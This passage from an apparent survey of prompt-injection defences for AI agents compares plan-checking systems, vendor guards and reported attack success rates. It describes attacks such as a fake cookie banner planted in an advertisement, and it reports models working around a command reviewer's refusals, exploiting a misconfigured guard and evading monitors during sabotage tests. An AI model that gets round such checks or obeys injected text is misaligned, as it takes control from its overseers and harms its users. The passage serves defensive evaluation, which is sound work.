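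Nikolaou and colleagues reduce wasted work by checking the plan before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts CaMeL's program into a set of states and checks every possible path against rules such as this one:

always (send money ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount is untrusted)

If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planner how the rule was broken, and the planner can try again. CaMeL alone would find the problem only when it reached the payment, perhaps after many other calls. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

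### Agents that operate a screen

Browsers and desktops are harder to protect this way, because the agent normally looks at the screen before every click. PRUDENTIA handles web pages by hiding posts and comments in variables while leaving the site's own buttons visible. On WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15–61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals. But the user only asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither task requires reading what strangers wrote.

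*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of desktop tasks. The planner has no access to the screen. It writes a plan in advance with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page, and a second model identifies what is on the screen. These plans average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

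The paper reports that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Of the tasks that an ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent can complete, the protected agent completed 57% in at least one of five attempts and 28% on the first attempt. With UI-TARS, a small open model, the paper reports a rise from 24.4% to 29.0% of all tasks, but the protected agent had three attempts at each. On first attempts alone, its score would be about 22%, slightly below the ordinary agent's. Running CaMeL this way used 1.9 times as many tokens as running the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it sends the full history to the planner at every step.

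An attacker can still mislead the model that looks at the screen. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Policies that check an action's arguments help little, because a click's arguments are just screen coordinates and its effect depends on what is at that position. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion. These checks stopped some versions of the attack but not others, and stricter settings interfered with ordinary tasks.

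## Results that vendors report from their own products

The makers of widely used agents mostly rely on model training and several layers of guards, which don't provide the kind of guarantee that CaMeL offers. Some publish test results for these combinations. The results cover newer models than most academic experiments do, but the company reporting a score has usually also chosen the test.

### The guards in current products

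The following table lists the main guards that vendors or outside researchers have described. The Microsoft entries date from EchoLeak in 2025.

| Product | Guard | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace with Gemini | Classifiers for injected text | Input |
| Google Workspace with Gemini | User confirmations, rules on chains of tool calls | Action |
| Google Workspace with Gemini | Cleaning of web addresses | Output |
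| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Classifier for injected text | Input |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link filter, limits on image sources | Output |
| OpenAI's agents | Confirmation policy, second model that reviews risky commands | Action |
| OpenAI's agents | Safe Url | Action and output |
| Claude | Confirmations in the browser extension, exact-address rule for fetching pages | Action |

Google's fixed rules are easier to change than its classifiers. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, engineers can change a rule on confirmations, web addresses or tool chains with a simple settings update, while a classifier needs new training data and retraining. Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers and public reports, then generates variants of them. It trains its classifiers on some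 variants and tests them on others.

*AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends that developers who build their own agents check user messages, tool results, retrieved content, messages from other agents and anything the agent reads from memory. AWS says retrieved content is the path developers most often miss, because they check only what the user types. It also recommends limiting the agent to approved sources where possible.

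AWS advises developers to block text even when its injection detector has low confidence that the text is an attack. That could cause many false alarms, since real injections are rare. In its advice on a different filter, AWS warns that false alarms lead teams to weaken or disable their guards. AWS gives no attack rates or false-alarm rates to help developers weigh missed attacks against false alarms.

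### The newest figures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two tests of indirect injection. In OpenAI's own test, attack success fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra, an 18-fold reduction. The other test used 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from the early 2026 rounds of its arena. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, only about a three-fold reduction.

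The attacks in the first test came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so Astra had already been trained against the kind of attacker used to test it. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half of the fixed prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, but it mentions no such separation for the injection tests. The Gray Swan attacks came from people in a public competition, so the three-fold reduction is probably the better guide to how much the model improved against unfamiliar attacks.

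Another test in the same document shows how much an agent's measured resistance can depend on the attacks used. An agent with a browsing task had no internet access but could reach a simulated message board, where posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time, although it had resisted 96% of the attacks in OpenAI's standard test. Astra followed none of them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not a typical rate either.

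Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, describes tests run without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products. Opus 5.5 roughly matched or outperformed Claude Opus 5 on every injection test Anthropic reports. Anthropic also found that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings.

The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Astra's rate was higher, at 8.5%, but the two companies may not have used the same attacks or settings. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and does not separate their effect from the model's.

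The Claude results also suggest roughly how large a difference must be to be meaningful. On the same benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 scored 2.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 2.8%. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards against misuse, so the gap of 0.2 percentage points may be chance, and Opus 5's lead of 0.6 points over Mythos 5 is not much larger.

Anthropic released its current pair of models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, which allow the company to offer it to everyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference between the two. These safeguards are mainly meant to stop users from misusing the model, so a customer should not assume that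 Fable's stronger ones also protect an agent from instructions in a stranger's email.

### One attempt and many attempts

A rate per attempt measures how often a single attack works, but an attacker who can keep trying cares more about the chance that at least one attempt works. These figures differ widely for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The same model had the lowest rate, 0.5%, in the first published arena results, which counted every attempt by every participant, good or bad.

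If the attempts were independent, the rate after 100 attempts would be about 99% instead of 63%. The gap is even larger for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. On another benchmark, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial digest of its system card, gives rates of 0.6% for one attempt and 4.8% for 100. If those attempts were independent, the rate after 100 would be about 45%.

The likely reason is that scenarios differ. Attacks may fail nearly every time in most scenarios and succeed often in a few. The average then overstates the danger for most uses of the agent and understates it for the vulnerable ones. A developer deciding where to place guards would learn more from a list of the scenarios where attacks succeeded than from the average.

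In its tests of Claude's browser extension, Anthropic gives an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but calculates the success rate as a share of all attacks. Readers could easily mistake this rate for the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds.

OpenAI's 0.21% is also an average over attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that these figures apply to OpenAI's test environments and do not measure the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how often attackers try, what the agent can do, and which other guards are in place.

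### Coding, browser and computer-use agents

In February 2026, VentureBeat compared what three developers disclosed about prompt injection and found that only Anthropic published attack success rates for up to 200 attempts and results with and without safeguards. In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded when the model acted as a coding agent, but attacks often succeeded when it acted as a computer-use agent.

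The table adds later Claude models. The coding figures come from Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarized Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.

| Agent | Model | Conditions | Attack success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
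| Computer use | Mythos Preview | 1 attempt | 0.43% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Browser | Mythos Preview | No safeguards | 0.68% (1 of 148) | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Coding | Fable 5 | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

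With Opus 4.6's safeguards on, the share of attacks that succeeded within 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. If the test was that small, the safeguards changed the outcome in only three scenarios, too few to estimate their effect precisely. The figures also cover all the safeguards together, so they don't show whether the reduction came from checking the screen's contents or checking the agent's actions.

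The change of model seems to have had a larger effect than the safeguards. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the success rate for a single attack attempt on computer use fell about 40-fold in two months. That comparison uses one attempt and the safeguards comparison uses 200, so the two effects are not on the same scale. The new model's benefit would also look smaller against an attacker who kept trying.

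A result of zero needs a margin of error as well. By the Wilson method used earlier for LivePI, zero successes in n scenarios leaves an upper limit of

1.96² / (n + 1.96²)

For Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios, the limit is about 2.9%. It applies only to scenarios like those tested, and a new kind of attack could succeed more often.

The coding results show why these tables can't be read as a simple record of change over time. Opus 4.6 scored 0% and the later Opus 4.8 scored 2.09%, but the test may have become harder in between. For example, Anthropic says it assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new benchmark. A model can also lead on one test and not on others. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic reported that it had the best result to date on the Gray Swan benchmark, but it scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

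### One guard switched off at a time

According to Gavish, Google simulates attacks on its own applications, such as Gmail and Docs, with and without a particular defence. This is the most informative kind of test because it can show how much each defence contributes while the others are running. But Gavish publishes no rates from these tests and says only that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful.

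Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how models handle prompt injection attacks with and without a guard. Reflection is an AI company that released Beam, its first open-weight model, with a program called Mirror for running it as an agent. The guard is a short passage in Mirror's developer message that tells the model to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. Reflection ran 11 models in Mirror both ways, on adapted versions of AgentDojo (949 attacks) and AgentDyn (560 attacks).

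The table shows the seven models with an unguarded attack success rate above 1% on at least one benchmark. The other four models had rates below 1% on both benchmarks without the guard, and no attack on them succeeded with it on.

| Model | AgentDojo: off | AgentDojo: on | AgentDyn: off | AgentDyn: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
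| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 0.3% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

The instruction lowered benign utility slightly, by an average of about 1.2 percentage points on AgentDojo and 0.3 on AgentDyn across all 11 models. Individual models' scores changed by up to 6.6 points in either direction, but a single task on AgentDyn is worth 1.7 points, so much of that variation may be chance.

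These results are far better than those of Lan and colleagues, whose small model usually leaked the secret despite a similar warning. Newer models may obey such warnings better, though GPT-OSS-120B still failed often. The attack probably matters too, because Reflection used one fixed message made to look as if it came from the user, and told the model in the guard that tool results never carry the user's instructions. Reflection acknowledges that the test does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

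OpenAI also reports the effect of its confirmation policy, a guard that sets when the agent should pause for the user's approval. The tests used realistic workplace applications, where ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions make mistakes likely. They measured unwanted actions in general, not injection.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
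|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy more than halved the overall rate for Sol but hardly changed it for Astra. It helped most with transactions, perhaps because an agent can easily recognise a payment as something to ask about. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks. The policy also relies on the model to decide when to ask, so an agent that has accepted a stranger's instruction might not ask. A program that requires approval for every payment to a new account would not depend on that decision.

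OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a more independent check called Auto-review. A second model evaluates certain commands before they run outside a restricted environment and blocks those it considers unsafe. OpenAI tested what agents do after a refusal. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, almost always by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in a badly configured version of the guard. Astra never tried to get around a refusal. The test measures how well agents comply with the guard's refusals, but not how many harmful commands the guard catches or how many harmless ones it blocks.

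OpenAI has also added a monitor that watches for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. One reason not to depend on it too much is that, in OpenAI's own tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection. It is unclear whether a stranger's text could produce the same behaviour.

### Later arena rounds and other outside tests

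Outside tests give the vendor less control over the attacks. The most regular is Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. According to Reflection, Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan held the first round in late 2025 and five more by August 2026. Participants try to make coding, computer-use and other tool-using agents leak or destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment.

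The arena gives vendors a common source of attacks that they did not write. But its attacks can become easier for later models to resist, because the developers that helped build the arena may learn from them. A model trained on similar attacks could then score well on a benchmark of old attacks but resist new ones less well.

An attacker that adapts to the tested model avoids part of this problem. Reflection hired Gray Swan to test Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. For the injection tests, Gray Swan took 85 records of agent sessions, inserted Shade's text where a stranger could have written it, and let the model continue from there. Gray Swan used its own agent program or OpenClaw, so Mirror's guard was presumably absent.

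Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but across the group of tests that included injection, the persistent search found a working attack in most scenarios. This is much less reassuring than Beam's 3.1% on the fixed attack, or 0.3% with the guard. The result comes from a different set of tasks, and Reflection warns against using it to compare models, because Gray Swan trained this attacker against Claude. An attack developed on Claude may work less well on Beam, which would make Beam look safer than it is.

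Most of these outside tests, including the arena's first published round, focus on models more than finished products. Gray Swan has since organised a three-week public competition with large prizes, co-sponsored by Reflection and other developers, in which people attack agents in the programs that customers use. Its results could show how much the vendors' added guards help against attackers the vendors did not choose.
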